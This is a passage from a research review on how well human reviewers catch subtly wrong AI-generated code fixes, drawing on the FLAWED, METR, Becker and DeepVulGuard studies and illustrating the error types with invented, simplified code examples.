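For the Linux vulnerability, known as Copy Fail, the graders treated the maintainers' fix as the right answer, but it contained an off-by-one error (a limit that is wrong by one), which the maintainers corrected one commit later. Of the 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 had the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from under 5% to about 8%. For Chrome, the graders also passed many patches that had moved the vulnerability instead of removing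 it. These grading mistakes made the models look better than they were, so incomplete fixes are probably still the most common failure, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

1Password also had a commercial reason to publish striking figures. The study launched its research group, whose web page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, shows the results alongside links to product demonstrations. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objects that the paper's "peer review" meant comments from three people in the industry, and that the paper overlooked earlier research. Some critics also have relevant ties. Trail of Bits, a security firm that called the study misleading, was OpenAI's partner in a patching project, and Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches so others can regrade them, and it later acknowledged that the constraints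 it chose may have limited what the models could do.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects. The researchers graded each patch with tests that the project's own maintainers had written for the fix, rather than with a model. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61%, so roughly a third of the patches that stopped the crash were faulty by this measure. The measure isn't perfect, since one correct fix failed only because the agent had added its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' file.

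Neither study had people review the patches under ordinary conditions, so they can't show which of these errors would reach a real project.

### Fragile fixes

1Password classified more than a third of the patches that fixed a vulnerability as "fragile". A fragile fix blocks the route to an unsafe operation but leaves the operation in place. In Spring AI, a library for adding language models to Java programs, text from a user could reach an evaluator, a component that runs short formulas. The evaluator could also run an attacker's commands. Both models often responded by escaping certain characters, which means marking them so that the evaluator reads them as ordinary text. Here is the idea in simplified form:

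```python
safe = text.replace("'", "\\'")       # put a backslash before each quote
evaluate("name == '" + safe + "'")    # can still run any command
```

The patch stops an attacker from getting out of the quoted text by typing a single quote. But if the attacker types a backslash and then a quote, the patch adds a second backslash before the quote, and in many languages two backslashes in a row stand for one ordinary backslash. The quote then ends the text, and the evaluator runs whatever follows. The correct fix is to use a restricted evaluator that can't run commands, whichever characters get through.

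1Password counted a fragile patch as successful if it closed every known attack. Hoodlet told Underhill that only about 17% of the patches in the best category addressed the root cause, but that figure seems to be a share of all patches, which is how the lab's own page gives it. The best category held 26.0% of all patches, and Underhill reports that 37.5% of those were fragile, which leaves about 16% of all patches.

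A reviewer who replays the original attack will see a fragile fix block it. To reject the fix, they have to know that escaping is a weak defence here, or know enough about the evaluator to find another attack that still works. Security specialists should therefore have an advantage, but no experiment appears to have compared how often specialists and other developers accept fragile fixes.

Bad guidance can also lead to a patch that looks right to the person who asked for it. Underhill reports that the models fixed the vulnerability in 65.0% of attempts with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. These rates appear to include fixes that changed other behaviour, because 1Password gives only 31% for clean fixes with correct guidance. If a developer misdiagnoses a bug and tells the model what to fix, the patch will probably match the misdiagnosis. When the developer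 reviews the patch, they may take that match as evidence that it is correct. 1Password didn't test this, but if it happens, the person who requested a patch would be a poor choice of reviewer.

### Complex code raises over-acceptance

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what reviewers miss. The researchers asked 385 participants to review a code change and decide whether to accept a proposed revision, an edit suggested in response to a reviewer's comment. Only some of the revisions were correct. They also varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label credited the revision to a person or an AI. Each participant saw only one combination of complexity and label.

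Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. There was no good statistical evidence that the labels had an effect or changed the effect of complexity.

A significant result doesn't show how large an effect is, but with 385 participants only a fairly large effect would be significant. By a rough calculation, if half of the participants judged a wrong revision and about half of those accepted it, the acceptance rates for simple and complex code would have had to differ by about 14 percentage points to reach significance.

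Singh and colleagues expected complex code to tire reviewers and make them less certain, so that they would rely on rules of thumb and on the suggested revision. The increase in over-acceptance fits this, but it could have happened because reviewers became worse at telling correct revisions from wrong ones or because they became less cautious. If they had only become less cautious, they would also have accepted more of the correct revisions.

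The reported effect is an average over all participants, so it doesn't show whether experienced reviewers were less affected. They might have been, since code that looks complicated to a newcomer may look familiar to someone who has worked with similar code for years. That is a guess, and comparing reviewers by years of programming alone wouldn't settle it, because the relevant experience might be with the particular project.

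The same error may be easy to see in one program and hard to see in another. The official fixes for the vulnerabilities in 1Password's study ran across several files or code paths. The models often left such fixes incomplete, and reviewers may be worst at noticing that something is missing when the code is complex.

Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 126 studies and found that functional and stability bugs were the most common. They also cite a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers who used language models said that syntax errors were the simplest to fix, but that misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases were hard to diagnose. However, those respondents couldn't report errors they never noticed.

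### The symptom goes, the cause stays

The code examples in the rest of this section are invented and simplified. The kind of knowledge matched to each error is inferred from what a reviewer would need to know to find an input that exposes it.

Suppose that a website's password-reset page crashes for some users. The function `find_user` treats capital and small letters as different, so it finds nothing when Ana types `Ana@example.org` but the site has stored `ana@example.org`. A model adds two lines:

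```python
user = find_user(email)
if user is None:       # added by the patch
    return             # added by the patch
send_reset(user)
```

The patch stops the page from crashing, but Ana never gets her email. In describing how to repair crashes found by automated testing, Meta (2025) separates analysing the crash from pinpointing its root cause, a step this patch skips.

To catch the error, a reviewer has to know the intended behaviour well enough to realise that Ana has an account and should receive an email, then ask why `find_user` returned nothing. A security specialist might even approve of the silent `return`, because sites often avoid revealing whether an address has an account.

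Eladawy and colleagues' experiment with deceptive patches comes closest to measuring how often people detect patches that hide a symptom, but the published results don't separate these from patches that were wrong in other ways.

### The same bug next door

A patch can repair one route to a bug and leave another route open. In the file-path example, the website might have two functions that send files to visitors:

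```python
def download(name):
    return send(resolve_inside(ROOT, name))   # patched

def preview(name):
    return send(ROOT + "/" + name)            # still vulnerable
```

The `download` function now resolves the full path and checks that it lies inside the folder. This fixes that function, but an attacker can still use `preview` to read the same forbidden files. The diff shows only `download`, so careful reading of every changed line won't reveal the problem.

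Mierczuk and colleagues found that the models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, and Underhill calls this "tunnel vision" about the attack in the prompt. A maintainer may remember that previews exist. A security specialist may habitually look for a second path, because the same mistake often appears more than once. A reviewer with neither kind of knowledge could still search the repository for other uses of `ROOT`, if they thought to.

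No published experiment appears to measure how often human reviewers notice that a machine-generated patch fixes one code path but misses a similar path that needs the same fix. Studies that show participants only a diff and the faulty method could easily underestimate how often maintainers would notice, because knowing the rest of the project would help them find the other path.

### Deleted functionality

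Some patches pass the tests by disabling the code that fails. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) studied Kali, a tool that generates only this kind of patch. It can delete code, force the program to always take one branch of a condition, or add a `return` that ends a function early.

Suppose that a server wrongly rejects a valid login token as expired. A patch of this kind might look like:

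```c
if (expired(token) && !(1))   /* now never true */
    return DENY;
```

In C, `!(1)` means false, so the server never rejects a token for being expired. The failing test used a valid token, which the server now accepts. If no test uses an expired token, the whole suite passes.

A reviewer with only basic knowledge of C can read the line and notice the strange condition. To reject the patch for the right reason, the reviewer must also know the intended behaviour, because removing the code is sometimes the correct fix. Kali produced a patch with the same `&& !(1)` for a bug in PHP, and it had exactly the same effect as the developers' fix, which deleted the whole `if` statement.

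Ginelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 4.6% of the patches from one Java version of Kali were correct, and 16% of those from another. A reviewer could reject every patch from the second version unread and be right 84% of the time, without distinguishing correct patches from wrong ones.

Some students in Cambronero and colleagues' experiment and in Papotti's were wary of patches that disabled or removed code, even correct ones. Reviewers may therefore miss wrong deletions less often than other errors, but they may also reject some correct ones. A large deletion is probably easier to notice than an early `return` in the middle of a long function, but neither experiment compared the two.

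### Wrong boundaries

A boundary error handles most inputs correctly and fails at the limit. Here a C program copies a name into a space of 16 characters, and the patch adds a length check:

```c
char name[16];
if (len > 16) return ERROR;   /* added by the patch */
memcpy(name, src, len);
name[len] = '\0';             /* marks the end of the text */
```

The program now rejects the 400 characters sent in the original attack, but it still accepts a name of exactly 16 characters. It copies the name into positions 0 to 15 and then writes the end marker into position 16, which is outside the buffer. The check should be `len >= 16`.

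To catch this mistake, the reviewer has to know that C counts positions from 0 and that text needs an end marker. Someone who knows the project well but rarely writes C may see a length limit of 16 next to a space of 16 and assume they match safely. A reviewer who suspects the limit can test it in minutes by trying names of 15, 16 and 17 characters with a memory checker running.

Experienced people make boundary errors too. In the Copy Fail case, the kernel maintainers' first fix was off by one, though they corrected it soon afterwards. This is a single case, so it can't establish a detection rate.

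Kaufman and colleagues' experiment is a little more informative. Its `i != j` assertion also failed only on unusual inputs, and participants accepted about half of the wrong assertions overall. But the experiment tested assertions, not patches, and the overall rate combines several kinds of error.

### Broken project rules

A patch can produce the right result in a way that the project forbids. Imagine that a bank's program forgets to charge a fee, and a model repairs it with one line:

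```python
account.balance -= fee
```

The balance is now correct and the tests pass, but the fee leaves the account without being recorded for the auditors. The bank requires every change to go through `ledger.post(account, -fee)`, which also makes that record.

Reviewers can catch this error only if they know the project or someone has written the rule down where they will see it. The line is good Python, and a security specialist from outside the bank would have no reason to know about `ledger.post`, though they might ask whether such changes need a record.

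AI may break rules like this fairly often. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports that CodeRabbit compared 470 open-source pull requests and found 10.83 problems per pull request with AI input and 6.45 per pull request without. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it benefits from bad news about AI code, and it admitted that it was hard to confirm which code AI had written. Its director of AI said that generated code often looks consistent but ignores a project's own patterns of naming, clarity and structure. Many of these violations will be much less serious than a missing audit record.

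That comparison counts problems but doesn't show how many of them human reviewers would have missed. Estimating how much better maintainers are at catching errors of this kind requires evidence about codebase familiarity.

### Behaviour that changes outside the diff

Sometimes the changed function is fine on its own, but other code depended on the way it used to behave. Here a patch stops a shop's price list from crashing when it contains an unknown product:

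```python
def load_price(code):
    if code not in prices:
        return 0              # the patch; this used to raise KeyError
    return prices[code]
```

In another file, the checkout had relied on the error:

```python
try:
    charge(customer, load_price(code))
except KeyError:
    ask_clerk(code)
```

Before the patch, an unknown product at the checkout sent the customer to a clerk. Now the customer gets it free of charge.

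A reviewer needs to know or look up what code calls `load_price`, and also what the checkout should do with an unknown product. The second question is harder because searching the code can find the callers but not what the shop wants. A shop employee who doesn't program might answer it faster than an engineer.

In 1Password's study, 20.1% of patches fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour. These include errors of this kind, as well as changes that a reviewer could see in the diff, such as rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. For example, one PHP patch in the Northwestern study stops a crash by raising an error for any unusual input, which breaks calls that PHP should handle. Both that patch and the correct one passed PHP's existing tests.

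People find changed behaviour hard to judge even when they can see it. Wang, Pradel and Liu remained unsure about most of the patches they inspected by hand, although they had a test that exposed each difference in behaviour. An ordinary reviewer also has to notice the difference first. For security patches, the closest evidence from people is Papotti's finding that students rarely called partially correct patches correct, but Papotti does not break this result down by where the change took effect.

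### Do different experts miss different errors?

If each error needs its own kind of knowledge, experts with different backgrounds should miss different patches. The examples above lead to these predictions, all of which are inference:

| Error | Most likely to notice | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom fixed, cause left | Someone who knows what the feature is for | Someone who sees a familiar safe pattern |
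| Fragile security fix | Security specialist | Developer who only replays the original attack |
| Missing sibling path | Maintainer, or anyone who searches for it | Anyone who reads only the diff |
| Deleted functionality | Someone who knows why the code was there | Someone who thinks the code is redundant |
| Wrong boundary | Expert in the language | Reviewer who checks only typical inputs |
| Broken project rule | Maintainer | Outside specialist |
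| Behaviour changed outside the diff | Someone who knows the callers | Newcomer to the project |

The evidence for these predictions is limited. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the one developer who found the logged password unprompted had seen warnings about such logs at work, while another developer wrongly thought MD5 was a good choice. Both cases suggest that people notice faults they have seen before, but each is one person's experience.

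Some reviewers might instead catch more errors of every kind because they check more. The engineer who asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained found a problem he hadn't thought of. If habits like this matter most, a careful generalist could outperform several kinds of expert, and a table of specialities would help little in assigning reviews.

Which wrong fixes each reviewer misses affects how much a second reviewer adds. Suppose a security specialist and a maintainer each catch half of the wrong fixes. If they catch the same half, the second review adds nothing. If their catches are unrelated, together they find 75%. If each catches exactly what the other misses, they find all of them. Each reviewer's detection rate is the same in all three cases, so researchers would need to record who caught which fix.

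They would also have to show every group the same patches, with several examples of each error and correct patches mixed in. If the only boundary error in the set were unusually easy to spot, boundary errors in general could look easy to spot. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli used part of this method in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. They planted defects in one small and two larger changes from a real open-source system and had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review them.

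The clearest evidence that specialists and maintainers are better at catching different kinds of wrong fixes would be if specialists caught more of the fragile fixes and maintainers caught more of those that break project rules. If specialists did better on both kinds but by different amounts, one gap might be smaller only because nearly everyone caught those patches.

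## Does knowing the codebase make reviewers better at catching wrong fixes?

Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, argued that people who don't know a project can hardly judge patches for it. He was criticising the evaluation of PAR, a repair tool that fills in ten templates for common fixes to common kinds of bug. Kim and colleagues, who built PAR, asked students and developers how acceptable they found patches from PAR, GenProg and human programmers, without revealing which was which. They concluded that PAR's patches were more acceptable than GenProg's, but none of the raters worked on the projects being patched.

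According to Monperrus, a rater judging a patch has to understand the bug report, trace how the fault leads to the failure, and foresee side effects. He considers this hardly possible in about half an hour per bug on unfamiliar code, especially without running the program, so he thinks the raters could judge only whether the code looked good. Judging by appearance could unfairly favour PAR, because its templates imitate human fixes. Monperrus, who also works on repair tools, expects machines to write some correct code that looks alien to people.

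Published accounts disagree about how many people took part. The original publication reports 89 students and 164 developers, but Monperrus counts 17 students and 67 developers, or 84 people. Tao and colleagues, who took their patch labels from PAR's ratings, report 85 raters. The two smaller totals nearly match, so they probably describe one part of a larger study.

The ratings still show which patches people find acceptable when they don't know the project, which is useful because such people do review code. But the ratings are poor evidence of correctness. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the patch that raters preferred was correct for only three of the five bugs.

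Monperrus argued his case without testing whether insiders judge patches better. A strong version of his claim would also go too far, because outsiders can sometimes recognize wrong patches. Papotti's students had never worked on the projects they reviewed, but they still rejected wrong patches somewhat more often than correct ones. A developer who knows that MD5 is weak can object to it in any program. Knowing the project should matter most when a patch is wrong for a reason specific to that project.

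### What does a maintainer know that an outsider doesn't?

Reviewers with general skill can work out what a patch does, but project knowledge helps them decide whether the program should do that and find what else depends on it.

| Project knowledge | Question it answers | Where an outsider could look |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | What should happen for this input? | Documentation, tests, the bug report |
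| Callers outside the diff | What else relies on this function? | A search of the repository |
| Unwritten rules | Does the project allow this approach? | Similar code, or a maintainer |
| Past incidents | Why is this odd line here? | Commit history, old bug reports |

A careful outsider can find some of this. For example, they can find the callers with a search, but they won't look for an unwritten rule they don't suspect exists. Familiarity with the codebase may help mostly by making reviewers aware that there is something to look for.

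A developer in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) described a line that had to stay in the program because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The AI didn't know about that case, and the developer found it hard to explain such things to the AI. If an AI-generated fix deleted a line like this, a reviewer who didn't know the codebase might welcome the simpler code.

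Maintainers don't know everything about their own projects, though. Another developer in the same study first learned of a helper function from an AI tool. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, so even people who have worked on one for years will be unfamiliar with parts of it.

### Stricter, or better at telling?

A maintainer might, like Ben in the earlier example, catch more wrong patches simply because they reject more patches of every kind. They have a reason to be strict, since they may have to look after the code for years. But if they rejected 80% of wrong patches, as Ben did, and only 20% of correct ones, as Ana did, d′ would double from 0.84 to 1.68, and they would be better at telling wrong patches from correct ones.

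Maintainers also reject some working patches for good reasons. A fix may be correct but far too long, or it may duplicate a function the project already has. If researchers count every rejection as a judgement that the patch was wrong, maintainers will look worse at recognising correct patches than they are, so researchers have to record why maintainers rejected each one.

### Maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

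A study published in March by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did record reasons. Four active maintainers of open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Going by the published sample sizes, 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

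The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they usually do, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They couldn't use the projects' automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human patches and about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, a figure calculated from the averages METR reports. To adjust for how strict and inconsistent maintainers are with any patch, METR divides the AI merge rate by the human one. It concludes that roughly half of the test-passing AI patches would not be merged.

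That adjustment is imprecise because the human baseline comes from only 47 patches. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted merge rate for AI patches between about 46% and 68%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, since their projects had already merged them.

Maintainers rejected patches because they didn't fix the problem or had bugs, because they broke other code, or because their quality was poor, which included long-winded code and departures from the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers objected to basic faults more often in patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than in those from its predecessor, although more of 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the patches passed the tests and failed only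 on code quality. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

Some of the rejections reflect strictness. The maintainers judged around 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable but would have merged only 68%, so at least half of the human patches they rejected were nearly ready. Strictness about finishing touches doesn't explain the low merge rate for AI patches, however. When METR counted every test-passing AI patch that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests alone.

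The 31 patches that had failed the tests come closest to a measure of detection. They covered 27 issues, and the maintainers approved a failing patch for only one of them. Treating each issue as one judgement, the maintainers rejected about 96% of the wrong patches and 32% of the human-written ones:

$$d' = z(0.96) - z(0.32) \approx 2.3$$

That is far above the 0.54 for Papotti's students, but the two figures aren't comparable. Patches that fail the tests are probably easier to spot than plausible patches, which are the ones that matter here. METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random and doesn't report whether the maintainers knew these had failed the tests. The maintainers may also have rejected some for style.

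Nobody independently checked the maintainers' objections to patches that passed the tests, so a maintainer who reported a bug may have caught a subtly wrong fix or made a mistake. The study also had no outsiders review the same patches. METR's own staff had reviewed AI patches for 18 tasks in an earlier study, but the human fixes for those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the new study.

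The difference between the test results and the maintainers' decisions also varied a lot by project. After METR's adjustment, it was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so their results can't separate the effect of a strict reviewer from the effect of demanding project rules.

### What do maintainers do with AI output in their own projects?

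METR's maintainers judged finished patches. In an earlier trial, Becker and colleagues, also at METR, studied 16 experienced developers using AI on their own open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits (saved changes) each. They completed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The trial took place in early 2025, and the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

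Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and when they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up on the AI's changes. All the developers said they modified AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

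This could mean that people who know a project are good at spotting bad suggestions, but an outsider might have rejected just as many, because the suggestions were often poor. Nobody graded the rejected code, so the trial can't show how many good suggestions the developers rejected or how many faults they missed. The researchers say that the code these projects merge rarely contains mistakes, but another developer has typically reviewed it first.

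AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The researchers suggest that knowing the project was one reason, since someone who already knows what to change has less use for a suggestion. This fits the idea that maintainers know things the AI doesn't, but the finding concerns how useful the AI was, not whether developers noticed its errors.

METR (2026) ran a follow-up study with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Those ten were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new developers 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, because some developers refused to take part without AI and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. It thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

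The update gives no new figures on how often developers accept AI suggestions or how much they check them, so the 44% is best read as describing early 2025. If developers now work faster with AI, the suggestions may be better, or developers may be checking them less. A study that measures only time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Security fixes in the developers' own code

In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) asked 17 Microsoft developers to try DeepVulGuard, a code editor tool that looks for vulnerabilities and uses GPT-4 to suggest fixes. After a demonstration on a small web server, each developer ran it on a project they were actively developing or knew well. The developers had a median of 11 years' experience, and more than half had expertise in building tools that analyse code for faults.

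The developers commented directly on 24 suggested fixes. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Developer's view of the fix | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Useful | 6 |
| Not adapted to the project | 5 |
| Didn't remove the vulnerability | 5 |
| Code inserted incorrectly | 4 |
| Broke existing functionality | 2 |
| Only a placeholder with instructions | 2 |

One fix that didn't suit the project was for a function that looked up a room by its number and deleted it from the database. DeepVulGuard rightly warned that an attacker might send something other than a number, and generated new code to clean the input. The developer would have preferred a simple check that the input was numeric, or one of the project's existing cleaning routines. Steenhoek and colleagues describe fixes like this as functionally correct, so an outsider who approved one wouldn't have let a vulnerability through.

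The seven fixes that left the vulnerability in place or broke something are closer to the subtle errors this report covers. The developers recognised these faults in their own projects, but the researchers classified the fixes from what the developers said about them. They didn't run attacks to check whether the developers were right, or whether the six "useful" fixes were safe.

Project knowledge also affected how the developers treated warnings. In one case, the tool warned that an attacker could redirect users to a malicious site. The developer dismissed the warning because the web address came from a database that only the company controlled. An outsider might have accepted an unnecessary fix. But the developer's belief about the database could be wrong, or could become outdated if someone adds a new way to edit the data.

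DeepVulGuard could change only one function at a time. One developer approved of a suggested change but said they would then have to find and fix every place that used the function. Today's coding agents can search a whole repository, so they should avoid some of these problems. They still can't look up project rules that nobody has written down.

### More objections don't always mean worse code

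LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) reports on a year of code changes at a large, unnamed technology company. AI-generated changes received 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked approval, and 1.39 times as many comments. The research appears to be *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), as both cover 3.52 million changes.

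LeadDev blames the AI's lack of context about the codebase. That would fit what the Microsoft developers said, but the article relies on comments from engineers and academics and doesn't measure how well the reviewers knew the code.

The company was also less likely to revert AI-written code after deploying it. Reviewers may have been too strict with AI changes that were already sound, or they may have caught the faults in review, leaving fewer in the deployed code. Researchers can't tell which happened from the number of objections. They would need to know whether the code was wrong before the reviewers objected.

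### Does writing code with AI weaken familiarity?

According to LeadDev, AI had written more than two-thirds of the new lines of known origin in that company's code by March 2026. Developers normally get to know a project partly by writing its code, so if they write less of it, they may be less able to catch wrong fixes later.

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, tested the first part of this idea. They ran their experiment six times across Italy, Spain and Switzerland, with 69 participants in total: 34 undergraduates, 13 master's students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did one programming task with AI and one without, and had up to 75 minutes for each. A language model then wrote questions about their code, such as where it performed a certain step or why they had chosen a certain approach. Participants could look at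 the code while they answered but couldn't use AI.

Participants completed far more of the task with AI. Their median score was 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it. But they knew their code slightly less well, answering a median of 87.5% of questions correctly with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for the task, the amount of code and other differences, the researchers estimate that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11).

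The difference was largest among master's students who wrote a set of tests from scratch. Those who worked without AI answered 93% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 55% for those who used it. Only 12 master's students did this task across the two groups, so a few weak answers could have changed the averages a lot. Undergraduates showed almost no difference, perhaps because their tasks left them fewer choices to explain.

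Martin-Lopez and colleagues say their questions measure only short-term understanding. They call this "code ownership", a term that in software engineering more often means long-term familiarity with code or responsibility for it. The professionals' scores fell too, but the researchers didn't test whether AI affected professionals and students differently.

A loss of 6 points immediately after writing the code could grow or disappear over time. Developers who write everything by hand forget details too, and after six months both groups might remember equally little. Developers who use AI might also work on more parts of a project but know each part less deeply. That could make them better at noticing a caller that should have been updated, but worse at explaining why a particular line exists. None of the participants reviewed a later fix to their code, so the experiment can't show whether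 the group that scored lower would have missed more errors.

### Do owners skim code they know?

Familiarity could also make reviewers careless. Someone who wrote a function may rely on their memory of what it does and barely read the patch. They may also trust an assumption that was true when they wrote the code.

In Becker and colleagues' survey, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, which is a little evidence against widespread skimming. But these self-reports may be wrong, since the same developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

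The Linux maintainers' off-by-one error in their first fix for Copy Fail is weak evidence of skimming, because they may have read the code closely and still got the limit wrong.

Maintainers in these studies also had reasons to be careful. METR paid its four maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Becker and colleagues recorded developers' screens, and Steenhoek and colleagues asked developers to think aloud. A maintainer with a long queue of pull requests might behave quite differently.

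METR checked whether its maintainers became more lenient or harsher as they saw more patches for the same issue, and found no sign of either. Each further round of review changed the chance of a merge by an estimated 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.7. But this doesn't prove that the maintainers stayed equally attentive, since a reviewer could approve just as many patches while getting worse at choosing which ones to approve.

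If owners do skim, they should miss more errors visible in the diff, such as a wrong length limit, than equally skilled outsiders do. They might still catch more errors that depend on a caller elsewhere in the codebase. Average detection could then be the same for both groups, even though familiarity helped with some errors and hurt with others.

### Has anyone assigned familiarity at random?

None of the studies described here assigned maintainers to projects. The maintainers had chosen their projects and stayed with them, often for years. They probably differ from outsiders in general skill and motivation as well as project knowledge, so even if a direct comparison showed that maintainers caught more wrong fixes, it wouldn't prove that familiarity was the reason.

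An exchange between two projects would deal with much of this. Suppose that maintainers of scikit-learn and pytest all judge the same correct and wrong patches from both projects, with these invented results for d′:

| | scikit-learn patches | pytest patches |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn maintainers | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| pytest maintainers | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The scikit-learn and pytest maintainers each do 0.5 better on their own project than on the other. More skilful people in one group would raise that group's scores on both projects, and easier patches in one project would raise both groups' scores on that project, so neither could produce this pattern alone. Researchers could calculate c in the same way to find out whether maintainers are also stricter on their own project.

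The exchange wouldn't rule out that people choose projects that suit them. Someone who joins scikit-learn may already know more statistics, which would help them judge its patches on their first day. To rule that out, researchers could randomly assign developers who know neither project to one of the two, and have them work on it for a few months before they review patches from both. Becker and colleagues' developers had spent five years on their projects, so a small effect after a few months could still mean a large one for long-standing maintainers.

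## Do AI labels and repeated exposure change how closely people look?

Reviewers say they check AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. In experiments, an AI label changes where people look and for how long, but there is little sign that it changes what they accept. In one large set of GitHub reviews from 2025, people approved agents' pull requests more often as they reviewed more of them. The published data can't show whether they stopped looking closely or the pull requests improved.

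### What reviewers say

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Each respondent answered matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they trusted the AI-written ones less at first, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. Other answers differed too:

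| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval while doubts remain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause a review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

For AI-written changes, respondents also relied less on test coverage and gave more priority to reading the tests and running the code themselves. These are good habits for catching plausible but wrong patches.

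But the survey relied on self-reports, and asking about human and AI changes side by side may have encouraged respondents to report a difference. Most also said they wouldn't block an AI-written change even if they still had doubts about it.

A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), appears to cover the same group of respondents. They didn't reject AI-written changes outright. Their willingness to put effort into reviewing one depended on whether it had a clear purpose, a limited scope and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these were missing, respondents were more likely to postpone the change, pass it to someone else or reject it. If reviewers really do this, the AI-written changes that get a full review are better prepared than the rest, which complicates any study of approval rates.

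### Do programmers trust a person's repair more than a machine's?

In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (2020), Alarcon, Walter and colleagues asked 51 programmers, with an average of 8.2 years of experience, to assess repairs by either a person or GenProg, the early repair tool. The programmers rated the human repairs as more trustworthy and were more willing to reuse them.

That result may reflect a bias against machines, or participants may simply have preferred better code. One group saw repairs written by people, and the other saw repairs generated by GenProg.

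In an earlier experiment by Ryan and colleagues, all the repairs came from GenProg, but some of the student participants were told that a person had made them. Alarcon and colleagues report that trust in the supposed person fell significantly as students saw more repairs, while trust in GenProg didn't. They suggest that GenProg's changes don't look like anything a human programmer would write, which would mean the students tolerated strange code from a tool but not from a person.

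Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, cite the same research as finding that inexperienced programmers trusted machine repairs more than human ones, while experts were less willing to accept machine repairs. Even combined with Alarcon's results, this does not establish that experience teaches people to distrust machines, because the programmers in Alarcon's experiment could have been reacting to real differences in the code. Both experiments also measured trust without comparing people's responses to correct and wrong patches, so an expert's lower trust could reflect either a better ability to tell them apart or more caution.

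### Does the label change the decision?

Changing only the label has a small or undetectable effect on acceptance. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 students reviewed pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. They accepted the machine-labelled ones less often, but Rahman and colleagues describe the association as small. The 385-participant experiment on code complexity found no good evidence that AI labels affected acceptance. Students in Amsterdam did switch towards patches with a false security-tool label, but that label implied specialist knowledge and came from their teachers.

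Bertram and colleagues gave ten students six patches for jFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. People had written four and a repair tool had generated the other two. Regardless of the real source, the researchers credited three of each student's patches to a tool and three to an invented programmer. Students accepted 60% of the patches credited to a tool and 52% of those credited to a programmer, and spent almost the same amount of time on both.

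With only 60 decisions, this is weak evidence that labels don't matter. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with reviewers accepting machine-labelled patches anywhere from 17 percentage points less often to 33 points more often.

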